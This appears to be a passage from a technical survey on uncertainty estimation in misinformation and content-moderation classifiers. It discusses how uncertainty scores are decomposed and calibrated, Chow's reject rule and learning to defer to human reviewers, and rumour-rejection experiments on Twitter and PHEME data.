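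C has low uncertainty on every score, but its predicted label may still be wrong. If C is a genuine report in an unusual style, five runs that learned the same shortcut will all classify it as fake with the same confidence.

Kochkina and Liakata list predictive entropy as a measure of model uncertainty, alongside variance and the variation ratio. Article A is a reason to doubt that label, because its predictive entropy is at the maximum although its runs are identical. The variation ratio ignores how far each run's probability is from 0.5. Runs of 0.51, 0.49, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.51 score 0.4, the same as article B, although they hardly differ. With two classes and five runs, the ratio can only be 0, 0.2 or 0.4, so a queue sorted by it would have many ties.

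*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of runs also limits mutual information. Suppose the average over five runs is 0.98, as for article C. The paper's proof for two classes implies that mutual information is greatest when four runs give exactly 1 and the fifth gives 0.9. It is then 0.05 bits out of a total of 0.14. With 50 runs, 49 could give 1 and one could give 0, and mutual information would be the whole 0.14. By the same calculation, five runs with an average above about 0.93 always have less mutual information than expected entropy, regardless of what the model has learned about the topic.

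This matters most for large models, which tend to be confident. In Christensen and colleagues' experiments on small photographs and handwritten digits, mutual information's share of the total fell as the networks grew from 4 million to 41 million weights, to roughly 20% for the largest. Adding runs raised that share again. Expected entropy was often better than mutual information at recognising images from classes left out of training, a task mutual information is supposed to be especially good at. A team should therefore not reuse a mutual information cutoff tuned for five runs of one model with fifty runs or a bigger model.

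### A learned noise term

Expected entropy is a by-product of repeated runs. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, instead train the network to estimate the noise in each input, and Kochkina and Liakata adapted the idea to rumours. Their network has one extra output $a$, which a formula turns into a positive variance $s$. During training, the program adds random noise of that variance to the raw class scores $v$, and repeats this $T$ times:

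$$s = \ln(1 + e^{a}), \qquad d_t = v + \sqrt{s}\,\epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Each noisy set of scores goes through the softmax function. The loss that Kochkina and Liakata print, for a post whose correct class is $y$, is

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \mathrm{softmax}(d_t)_y$$

The training loss is a weighted sum of this term and the ordinary cross-entropy loss. After training, one run gives the aleatoric score, $s$. Because the method changes the loss, it can also change the classifier's accuracy, unlike dropout at prediction time.

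The printed formula does not give the noise its intended effect. Noise should lower the loss on posts that the network gets wrong, by moving some of the samples towards the correct class, so that the network learns a large $s$ for hard posts. For example, if the wrong class leads by 4 points in a two-class post, the correct class has a probability of 0.018 and the loss is 4.0. Noise that shifts the lead by 6 points in either direction gives the correct class a probability of 0.88 in one sample and almost 0 in the other. The losses are 0.13 and 10.0, and their average, 5.1, is higher than the loss without noise. Averaging the two probabilities before taking the logarithm, as Kendall and Gal do, gives 0.44 and a loss of 0.82.

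Cross-entropy is a convex function of the raw scores, so adding noise to those scores cannot lower the average loss. If Kochkina and Liakata's code follows the printed formula, training would have pushed $s$ towards zero for every rumour, and their aleatoric scores would have little to do with ambiguity.

### Ranking errors and being calibrated

Ranking quality and calibration need separate measures. Ranking quality is whether wrong predictions get higher uncertainty than right ones, while calibration is whether the stated probabilities match how often the model is right.

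Expected calibration error (ECE) is the measure on which the PHEME rumour model scored 0.646. For $n$ predictions in $M$ confidence bins $B_m$, each with its own accuracy and mean confidence, the formula is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

For ranking, the usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score $u$ than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half:

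$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(u_{\text{wrong}} > u_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(u_{\text{wrong}} = u_{\text{right}})$$

A score that sorts at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The risk-coverage curve shows what the ranking is worth in use. It orders the predictions from least to most uncertain, keeps the first $k$, and plots the error rate among them (the risk) against the share kept (the coverage):

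$$\mathrm{risk}(k/n) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i$$

where $e_i$ is 1 if the $i$-th least uncertain prediction is wrong and 0 otherwise. The area under this curve is the average risk over all values of $k$, so lower is better.

Suppose a classifier labels ten articles, seven correctly with a confidence of 0.99 and three incorrectly with a confidence of 0.85. Every correct label ranks above every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. At 70% coverage the risk is zero, and the area under the risk-coverage curve is 0.065, the lowest possible with three errors in ten. Yet the ECE is $0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.85 = 0.262$, which is very poor. Now suppose another classifier also gets seven right but gives every article a confidence of 0.70. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so sending its least certain cases to a person would be no better than sending cases at random.

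Whether the order of the scores or their calibration matters depends on the decision rule. A team that can check three articles out of ten needs only the order, and the badly calibrated classifier would give it the right three. A rule that acts automatically on any prediction with a confidence above 0.80 needs calibration, and with the same classifier it would accept all three errors. For a two-class model, temperature scaling can lower ECE without changing the order of the cases, so a lower ECE is not evidence that a method finds errors better. Kochkina and Liakata state that their scores only order the cases and that the scales differ between datasets.

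Variance and mutual information are not probabilities, so expected calibration error (ECE) does not apply to them directly. When a metric needs a confidence, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, rescale each uncertainty score and subtract it from 1, but the result depends partly on the rescaling. They compared nine kinds of score on a multilingual BERT model that classifies sentences as simple or complex, and the ranking of the scores changed with the metric. Plain softmax confidence did well on nearly all the metrics. Dropout variance and mutual information were strong on ECE, especially in English, but their results varied more between training runs.

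ECE depends on the choice of bins, which can be a problem for small misinformation datasets. With the 15 bins that Khallaf and Sharoff use, the 28 test rumours of RumourEval 2017 would average fewer than two per bin. AUROC compares the uncertainty of a model's errors only with that of its own correct answers, so a poor classifier can have a higher AUROC than a good one and still make more mistakes at every level of coverage.

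### Are there really two kinds of uncertainty?

Treating expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty assumes that the two formulas measure different things. Researchers have heavily criticized that assumption, though none of the criticism is based on misinformation data. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues argued in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) that mutual information measures how far the candidate models diverge and is a poor measure of ignorance.

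*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives an example in which two definitions of epistemic uncertainty disagree. Suppose training has ruled out every model except two, one certain that a post is fake and the other certain that it is real. Mutual information is then at its maximum of 1 bit, but a definition based on the number of remaining models would put epistemic uncertainty at nearly zero, because only two are left.

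The opposite case is a learner that considers every probability between 0 and 1 equally plausible, which looks like complete ignorance. Its mutual information is only 0.28 bits, by a calculation in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026). Alamri and colleagues reply that this is no defect. Mutual information follows from the choice of log-loss, and a different loss gives a different measure. With squared loss, for instance, the split for each class is

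$$\bar{p}_k(1 - \bar{p}_k) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{t,k}(1 - p_{t,k}) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_{t,k} - \bar{p}_k)^2$$

For article B this gives $0.25 = 0.105 + 0.145$. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses the variance version because it avoids the properties that Wimmer and colleagues criticised. Mutual information is still a sensible score for choosing posts to label in the two-model case, because one label would resolve the disagreement between the models, but it is a worse measure of how little the model knows.

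A more practical objection is that aleatoric and epistemic scores hardly differ on real data. Kirchhof and colleagues report that Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve methods and found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Aleatoric scores spotted unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic scores did, and epistemic scores predicted disagreement among human annotators as well as aleatoric scores did. Some correlation is inevitable, because both scores are calculated from the same few sets of probabilities and both are near zero whenever the model is confident.

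*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), however, offers some evidence that the two kinds of uncertainty can be scored separately, in a model that predicts human-readable concepts before its final answer. The variance across an ensemble followed the model's errors, and a separately learned ambiguity score followed human disagreement, but only where the data recorded how annotators had disagreed. The misinformation collections described earlier mostly give one verdict per item, so a classifier trained on them would have no record of disagreement from which to learn such a score.

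Calling epistemic uncertainty "reducible" also causes trouble. It is supposed to shrink with more data, but Alamri and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial two-class problem and found that overconfident ones became more uncertain as examples were added, while their predictions came closer to the truth. Networks with one or two units per hidden layer stayed too uncertain even with 20,000 examples. The usual reading would attribute this excess uncertainty to noise in the data, yet wider networks removed it. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman similarly argue in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) that current estimators leave out the error from a model that is too simple or otherwise biased.

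Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose dropping the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and deriving uncertainty from the decision at hand. They regard mutual information as an estimate, sometimes a poor one, of how much uncertainty further data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) keeps the aleatoric category but divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that needs a different kind of information.

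In Alamri and colleagues' summary, Sale and colleagues (2026) defend the original split by arguing that it is always relative to a stated setup and that its critics have found faults in particular formulas. Alamri and colleagues largely agree, provided that people say which resource would reduce the uncertainty. That condition probably settles the dispute over definitions, but it doesn't make the two scores any less correlated.

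A classifier that reads only the text often lacks the evidence to tell whether a story is true. Ten thousand more labelled posts might leave article A at 0.5, because its wording fits a true story as well as a false one. This uncertainty is usually called irreducible, yet a journalist could remove it with a phone call. A low mutual information score may therefore justify not labelling the article for training, but it doesn't justify withholding it from a reviewer.

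## Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers

An uncertainty score ranks cases, but someone still has to decide how uncertain a case must be before a person reviews it. If the threshold is too low, reviewers waste time on cases the classifier would have got right, and if it is too high, avoidable errors get through. C. K. Chow published the standard solution in 1957 and 1970, for machines that read printed characters. The rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss.

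### Chow's rule

Let $p$ be the probability that a post is false. The system can leave the post alone, flag it as false, or send it to a reviewer. Leaving it alone costs $c_m$ if it is false (a missed falsehood), flagging it costs $c_w$ if it is true (a wrong flag), and a review costs $c_r$ either way. The expected costs are

$$\text{leave: } p\,c_m \qquad \text{flag: } (1-p)\,c_w \qquad \text{review: } c_r$$

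Review is the cheapest action when it costs less than both of the others, which happens when

$$\frac{c_r}{c_m} < p < 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_w}$$

A platform that worries more about suppressing true statements than about missing false ones might assign a loss of 1 to a missed falsehood, 5 to a wrong flag and 0.2 to a review. It would then leave a post unflagged if the probability that it is false is below 0.2/1 = 0.20, flag it if the probability is above 1 − 0.2/5 = 0.96, and send every post in between to a person.

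| Probability of being false | Leave | Flag | Review | Cheapest action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 4.50 | 0.20 | leave |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.20 | review |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | review |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.20 | flag |

When a wrong flag and a missed falsehood are equally harmful, the band of probabilities sent to review is symmetrical around 0.5. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives it as $c$ to $1-c$, where $c$ is the loss assigned to a review relative to an error. When one error is worse than the other, the band is asymmetrical. In the example, a post at 0.90 goes to a reviewer and a post at 0.10 does not, although both have the same entropy and the same margin. A team that sorts its queue by entropy therefore assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the two errors are equally harmful.

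Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the rule for any number of classes and any table of costs $\ell(y, \hat{y})$ for predicting $\hat{y}$ when the truth is $y$. The system works out the expected cost of its best prediction,

$$r(x) = \min_{\hat{y}} \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, \ell(y, \hat{y})$$

and defers when $r(x)$ exceeds the price of a review. If every error costs 1, $r(x)$ is 1 minus the largest class probability, which is the least-confidence score. Mutual information has no place in the formula. Articles A and B from the previous section both average 0.50 and both go to a reviewer, although the runs agree on one and disagree on the other.

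The rule depends on accurate probabilities. If a classifier gives a post a 0.97 probability of being false, the system flags it at an expected cost of 0.15. If only 80% of such posts are false, the true expected cost is 1.0, five times the cost of a review. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) adds that people usually don't know the costs either. Recalibration helps with the probabilities, but *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) explains why calibration alone cannot fix a poor ranking of cases.

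### When the reviewer can be wrong

So far a review costs 0.2 and nothing more, because the reviewer is always right. Suppose instead that reviewers reach the wrong verdict on one post in ten, whether the post is true or false. Their mistakes do the same damage as the classifier's, so the expected cost of a review becomes

$$0.2 + 0.1\,\big[\,p + 5(1-p)\,\big] = 0.7 - 0.4p$$

and the band shrinks from 0.20–0.96 to 0.50–0.93. Nearly all of the change is at the lower end. Most posts there are true, and a reviewer who reads enough of them will sometimes flag one, at a cost of 5.

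With these costs, no post is worth sending to reviewers who are wrong more than 38% of the time. The untrained labeller for *All-in-one* disagreed with the journalists about that often. The comparison is rough because those labels had three classes, but a platform that staffs its review queue with untrained people could gain little or nothing from deferral.

### Thresholds without a price

Many teams know how many posts they can review but cannot express the cost of a review in the same units as the cost of a missed falsehood. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes this case, where the bottleneck is how fast people can process what the system sends them. Suppose 1,000 posts arrive each day and reviewers can handle 50, so the system ranks the posts by $r(x)$ and sends the top 50. With the costs above, the expected cost peaks at a probability of 0.83, where leaving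 and flagging are equally expensive, and falls five times as fast above that point as below it. If the fiftieth post has an expected cost of 0.6, reviewers see the posts with probabilities between 0.60 and 0.88, and the team is behaving as if a review cost 0.6. If a review actually costs 0.2, hiring more reviewers would save more than it costs.

Assuming a fixed review capacity also leaves out the effect of waiting. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the usual practice on platforms as two fixed thresholds, one for removing a post and one for sending it to review, and points out that congestion delays the reviews. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the penalty for deferral depend on the state of the queue. If a long queue raises that penalty from 0.2 to 0.5 in the example, the band narrows to 0.50–0.90. Accounting for delay would matter a good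 deal for rumours, which can spread widely while they wait for review.

A team can also set an acceptable error rate for the automatic decisions and defer as few cases as possible while staying within it. The resulting threshold is looser than people tend to expect. Suppose 900 easy posts each have a 1% chance of error, 100 hard ones each have a 20% chance, and the target is 2%. Deciding all the easy posts automatically gives nine expected errors. The system can then decide 50 of the hard ones as well, for 19 expected errors in 950 decisions, which is exactly 2%. Each of those 50 posts has an error risk ten times the target, and the system picks them at random from 100 equally risky ones.

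Franc and colleagues proved that starting from a penalty for deferral, a limit on review capacity or a target error rate leads to the same kind of rule. The system decides a case itself if the expected loss is below a threshold and defers it if the loss is above. It chooses at random only when the two are equal, which is rare when scores are continuous. The threshold depends on the starting point.

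Some methods for meeting a target error rate come with statistical guarantees. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) sets the threshold on a trained image classifier so that the error rate stays under the target with high probability, but it leaves controlling false positives and false negatives separately as an open problem. A platform that regards a wrong flag as five times worse than a miss would need that control. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) derives guarantees from conformal prediction, which turns scores into error rates without assuming a particular distribution of data. Such guarantees still require new cases to resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and breaking news may not.

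### Learning to defer

A price, a capacity or a target treats reviewers as equally reliable on every case. Learning to defer drops that assumption. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the fewest errors come from deferring when

$$\max_k \, P(y = k \mid x) \;\le\; P(m = y \mid x)$$

where $m$ is the reviewer's verdict. A classifier that gives its best label a probability of 0.70 would hand over a political claim if the reviewer gets 90% of such claims right, and keep a medical claim on which the same reviewer gets 60%.

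Their network has one output for each class and an extra one for "defer". If $q$ stands for the softmax probabilities over all of these, the training loss for one example is

$$L = -\log q_y - \mathbb{1}[m = y]\, \log q_{\text{defer}}$$

The second term applies only when the reviewer was right, so the network learns to defer on the kinds of cases the reviewer handles well. Because the same network learns both to classify and to defer, it can also focus less on classifying those cases and more on the rest.

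A simpler method trains a classifier and a separate model of the reviewer, then compares their confidence. The combined system's gain over this method depended on the amount of data. With 2,000 training images and a simulated reviewer, the combined system was right 70.1% of the time, against 62.3% for the simpler method. On 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither, with simulated reviewers who made more mistakes on one dialect, it was right 92.9% of the time, against 92.4%.

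Learning to defer requires training examples that include both the correct label and the reviewer's own verdict, even when that verdict is wrong. Misinformation datasets mostly lack reviewers' verdicts, so someone would have to collect them first.

Newer systems put a larger model between the classifier and the person. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, start with a small language model, pass doubtful questions to a bigger one, and send what is still uncertain to a human expert. They choose the thresholds to minimise

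$$P(\text{error without deferral}) + \lambda_c\, \mathbb{E}[\text{computing cost}] + \lambda_a\, P(\text{deferral})$$

which is Chow's calculation with one more action to pay for. On science and medical exam questions the cascade was more accurate than single models in most cases, at a lower cost. It counts the expert's answer as the truth, however, so the problem of fallible reviewers comes back.

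### Two studies of moderation

The most useful tests of uncertainty-based review on text come from moderation of abusive comments. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, trained BERT on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and tested it there and on a million comments from about 50 English-language news sites. They compared a plain network against MC dropout (10 runs), a deep ensemble (10 networks) and two versions of a method that turns BERT into an approximate Gaussian process. The system sent between 0.1% and 20% of the comments to a simulated moderator who never made mistakes.

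They tried two ways of choosing those comments. One, already common on platforms, sends the comments with the highest probability $p$ of being toxic. The other sends those with the highest $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.5. For a share $\alpha$ of comments reviewed,

$$\text{system accuracy} = \text{classifier accuracy} + \alpha \times \text{review efficiency}$$

where review efficiency is the share of reviewed comments that the classifier would have got wrong. A classifier that is right on 92% of comments and sends 10% to a moderator reaches 96% if its review efficiency is 0.4.

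Choosing comments for review by uncertainty raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. It also raised the combined system's AUROC for separating toxic from harmless comments by about 0.01, a larger gain on the Wikipedia comments than any change of model produced. The five models differed little in how well their uncertainty identified errors. On the Wikipedia comments, the area under the precision-recall curve for finding errors ranged from 0.402 to 0.416, and MC dropout scored lowest. Ensembles gave the best combined systems, largely because they were better classifiers.

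Choosing comments by uncertainty lost its advantage in review efficiency when moderators reviewed a large share of the comments. This happened sooner on the news sites, where only 2.5% of comments were toxic. The classifiers produced more false alarms than misses, so reviewing the most toxic-looking comments eventually caught more errors. The score $p(1-p)$ also gives both kinds of error the same weight. For platforms that may remove a post only after a person approves, Kivlichan and colleagues suggest sending reviewers a mixture of the most toxic-looking and the most uncertain posts.

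Andersen and Maalej (2022), in *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers*, asked when reviewers should stop. They tested three classifiers and four ways of estimating uncertainty (plain softmax, MC dropout, Bayes by Backprop and an ensemble of five models) on 40,000 Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not, 50,000 film reviews and 18,846 newsgroup posts. The simulated reviewer took the most uncertain texts first and always gave the correct label. Reviewing stopped where the accuracy curve was furthest above the straight line expected from random selection.

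At that point people had reviewed between 24% and 36% of the texts. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, had risen by 5.1 to 11.2 points, to between 97.6% and 99.4%. Review load fell most on the toxic comments, by 73.3% compared with random selection. DistilBERT with MC dropout went from an F1 score of 94.1% to 99.4% after people reviewed 23.9% of these comments, whereas with random selection they would have had to review about 89% to reach the same score.

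Random selection is a weak baseline, though. Plain softmax confidence reached the same 99.4% with 24.5% of the comments reviewed, so 50 dropout runs per comment saved about 60 reviews in a test set of 10,000. Least confidence was also the most reliable score to compute from the probabilities, which is consistent with Chow's rule when all errors are equally serious.

The stopping point ignores the cost of each review. In that best case, only about one review in five corrected an error. Reviewing 24% of claims would also be unworkable at platform scale, since the first section's estimate of 1,000 checkable claims a minute implies roughly 345,000 reviews a day.

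*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic idea of capacity, based on 540,000 hand-labeled tweets from a single day in 2022. No automatic classifier could identify hate speech reliably, but half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. In a simulation, moderators worked down a list sorted by predicted hatefulness and early engagement. With the numbers of moderators that Twitter had reported, this prevented only 24.5% of exposure to hate, on average across six languages.

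Chow's rule should also account for engagement. If a post reaches ten times as many people and both kinds of error become ten times as costly, the review band in the example widens to 0.02–0.996, so almost any doubt about a very popular post justifies a review.

### How reviewers respond to deferral

Simulations assume that people decide deferred cases as if no model existed. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Each clinician read nine real cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The first three cases came without a model. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of the model's predictions, while for 134 clinicians a message that the model deferred to them replaced the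 doubtful predictions.

The researchers used the true diagnoses, not a real uncertainty score, to choose which predictions to hide. They hid every wrong prediction and some correct ones, which made up 11% of the hidden predictions. The results below are for the conditions where the model was liable to mislead.

| | No model | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
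| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra false positives but none of the extra false negatives. The remaining gap in accuracy, 55% against 62%, was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a withheld prediction to mean that the condition was absent, although all of them had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference, and the experienced group also contained more physicians. A real uncertainty score would hide fewer of the wrong predictions, so this is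 probably a favourable test of withholding.

If fact-checkers reacted the same way, they would let through more falsehoods among the claims the classifier had deferred. An alternative is to show the prediction with a warning. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, call this selective friction and argue that it is easier to defend under British discrimination law than hiding the prediction. Their analysis is legal, and they say it is uncertain whether warnings improve decisions. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians who saw the wrong predictions, with no warning, did worst.

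Deferral also changes reviewers' work, because the model handles the easy cases and leaves them the difficult ones. Clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale) than when they worked without a model (1.17). *Needling Through the Threads* (2025) summarises research that links reviewing large volumes of toxic content to burnout, stress and secondary trauma.

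### Who gets the benefit

Deferral usually raises average accuracy, but the gain can go mostly to groups that the classifier already handled well. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) covers five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which a shortcut predicts the label for most examples and fails for the rest. In a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, for example, the shortcut was whether a comment mentioned Christianity. On a dataset of sentence pairs, deferring the least confident half raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 65% to 75% and for the next worst from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. On photographs of faces, the worst-served group's accuracy fell as the classifier deferred more. Results were similar whether confidence was measured with MC dropout or softmax.

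Deferral can miss errors because a classifier that relies on a shortcut can be wrong with high confidence where the shortcut fails, and those cases are not sent to reviewers. For example, a misinformation classifier that has learned the house style of a news agency would confidently label small publishers' true stories "fake", and no reviewer would see them. Jones and colleagues found that deferral helped every group when they had first trained the classifier to be about equally accurate on all of them, but this training requires knowing which group each example belongs to.

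A fair reviewer does not necessarily make the combined system fair. In Mozannar and Sontag's hate speech test, the classifier's false positive rate was 0.226 higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. A simulated reviewer had a gap of 0.03. When the system decided whether to defer by comparing the classifier's confidence with the reviewer's, the combined system's gap rose to 0.449. With another simulated reviewer, who made more mistakes on tweets not in African-American English, it fell to 0.151.

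Human review can also delay some groups more than others. Sargeant and colleagues, writing about credit and reoffending decisions, note that groups with less training data tend to receive more uncertain predictions, and therefore more manual review and longer delays. Speakers of a minority dialect could likewise wait longer for decisions on their posts. Rabanser also shows that somebody can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny people service while its accuracy stays high, so a high deferral rate for one group does not prove that the uncertainty is genuine.

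### From moderation to fact-checking

The cost calculation applies to false claims as well as abusive comments, but the savings measured in comment moderation may not. A moderator usually judges a comment from the same words the classifier received, whereas a fact-checker can look for evidence elsewhere, so a fact-checker's review adds more information and should be worth more. The classifier's confidence is also less trustworthy for false claims, because wording is weaker evidence of truth than of abuse.

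The simulations also leave out reviews that fail because nobody can establish whether the claim is true. If half of the reviews end without a verdict, the platform still bears the review cost of 0.2 in those cases and must then either leave the post or flag it. The band in the example shrinks from 0.20–0.96 to 0.40–0.92.

Time per case also varies much more. If a claim with an expected cost of 0.8 takes three hours to check and claims with an expected cost of 0.3 take ten minutes each, a reviewer could check 18 of the second kind in the same time and avoid 5.4 units of cost instead of 0.8. A queue for fact-checkers should therefore rank claims by expected cost avoided per minute, which requires an estimate of how long each check will take. Kivlichan and colleagues and Andersen and Maalej count every review equally.

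Neither moderation study used real reviewers, and the clinicians were not checking claims. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) had people check facts with help from a language model, but it examined how transparent the steps of the process should be and did not test deferral. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a system on X in which a language model drafts a note after someone flags a post as potentially misleading, and human contributors rate the draft. The contributors start from the model's answer, so wrong drafts might mislead them as wrong predictions misled the clinicians. An experiment like Jabbour's, but with fact-checkers, could compare a hidden verdict, a verdict with a warning and no model. It would show which kind of deferral lets the fewest falsehoods through.

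## Tests of uncertainty-based deferral on rumours and fake news

Kochkina and Liakata ran the most complete test of deferral on misinformation, using three sets of Twitter conversations. On Twitter 15 and Twitter 16, removing about a third of the conversations raised accuracy on the rest by around 14 percentage points. PHEME is the only set that tests the classifier on news events missing from its training data. On that set, the classifier was still wrong on 60% of the remaining conversations after more than half had been removed. Several other teams have estimated uncertainty in fake news classifiers, but most never checked whether the uncertain predictions were wrong more often.

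### Rejecting rumours

Kochkina and Liakata used their branch-LSTM, an LSTM network for the branches of a conversation, as the classifier. It receives each tweet as the average of pre-trained vectors for its words. They applied MC dropout and measured disagreement between runs mainly with the variation ratio. They also tested the learned noise score, and compared both with softmax confidence from a single run.

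Kochkina and Liakata chose conversations for removal in two ways. The simpler way ranks the conversations by a single uncertainty score and removes the most uncertain. The other trains a rejection classifier to predict whether the branch-LSTM is right, using all the uncertainty scores, the average class probabilities and the predicted label. It removes every conversation where it predicts an error, so nobody has to choose a threshold. For the rejection classifier, they tried a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a boundary between two classes, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

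Kochkina and Liakata set aside one part of each dataset for the rejection classifier, because it has to learn from conversations that the branch-LSTM has not trained on. In PHEME, that part was the Charlie Hebdo shooting, which left seven events to train the branch-LSTM on for each event they tested. Twitter 15 and 16 each come in five balanced parts of similar size.

The table gives accuracy on the remaining conversations, with macro F (the average of the F1 scores for each class) in brackets. Within each row, all methods removed the same number of conversations.

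| Dataset | All conversations | Removed | Rejection classifier | Dropout disagreement | Softmax confidence | Learned noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter 15 | 0.671 (0.670) | 402 (SVM) | 0.806 (0.801) | 0.801 (0.795) | 0.794 (0.788) | 0.656 (0.632) |
| | | 504 (forest) | 0.834 (0.829) | 0.836 (0.828) | 0.818 (0.811) | 0.662 (0.624) |
| Twitter 16 | 0.755 (0.756) | 184 (SVM) | 0.895 (0.893) | 0.885 (0.878) | 0.878 (0.868) | 0.751 (0.744) |
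| | | 197 (forest) | 0.897 (0.892) | 0.887 (0.878) | 0.884 (0.873) | 0.755 (0.747) |
| PHEME | 0.278 (0.225) | 1,057 (SVM) | 0.399 (0.196) | 0.350 (0.235) | 0.332 (0.239) | 0.306 (0.216) |
| | | 1,179 (forest) | 0.378 (0.235) | 0.346 (0.227) | 0.329 (0.236) | 0.311 (0.217) |

On Twitter 15, any sensible uncertainty score gives nearly all the benefit. The branch-LSTM misclassified roughly 362 of the 1,100 or so conversations left for testing. If people reviewed 402 conversations picked at random, they would find about 132 of those errors. They would find about 218 if the conversations were chosen by softmax confidence, 223 by disagreement between repeated dropout runs, and 226 by the SVM rejection classifier. Kochkina and Liakata conclude that the rejection classifier had the best accuracy on every dataset, but on Twitter 15 its random forest version was slightly behind dropout disagreement.

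Deferral looks much less practical on PHEME. Even if reviewers labelled all 1,057 removed conversations correctly, the combined system would be right on only about 72% of the total, and people would have labelled more than half of the conversations. Labelling every rumour in PHEME as true would be right 44% of the time, which is more accurate than the branch-LSTM both before and after the removals.

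Macro F fell from 0.225 to 0.196, close to the 0.190 that a classifier would score if it called every remaining conversation true and was right on 39.9% of them. The SVM therefore seems to have kept little except rumours that the branch-LSTM had labelled true. This fits another of Kochkina and Liakata's findings, that true rumours had significantly lower uncertainty than false or unverified ones on all three datasets. Plain softmax confidence had the best macro F on PHEME in both rows.

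### Comparing scores within one event

The comparison also depends on how Kochkina and Liakata combined their results. Cross-validation trains a separate network for each held-out part of the data. They pooled the predictions of all these networks before removing the most uncertain, although uncertainty scores from separately trained networks may be on different scales. In an appendix they repeated the test but removed the most uncertain share within each event or part. The next table compares the two procedures when half of the conversations remain. Its starting accuracies differ from those above because these networks trained on all the available data.

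| Dataset | Nothing removed | Softmax: pooled | Softmax: within | Dropout: pooled | Dropout: within | Noise: pooled | Noise: within |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter 15 | 0.591 | 0.723 | 0.741 | 0.821 | 0.753 | 0.649 | 0.603 |
| Twitter 16 | 0.788 | 0.951 | 0.938 | 0.957 | 0.954 | 0.810 | 0.835 |
| PHEME | 0.385 | 0.386 | 0.400 | 0.391 | 0.413 | 0.528 | 0.386 |

On Twitter 15, dropout beat softmax confidence by almost ten points when the predictions were pooled and by 1.2 points when they were not. Within events or parts, its lead was between one and two points on all three datasets. That range is probably the fairest estimate of what dropout adds for this classifier, and dropout requires many runs per conversation instead of one.

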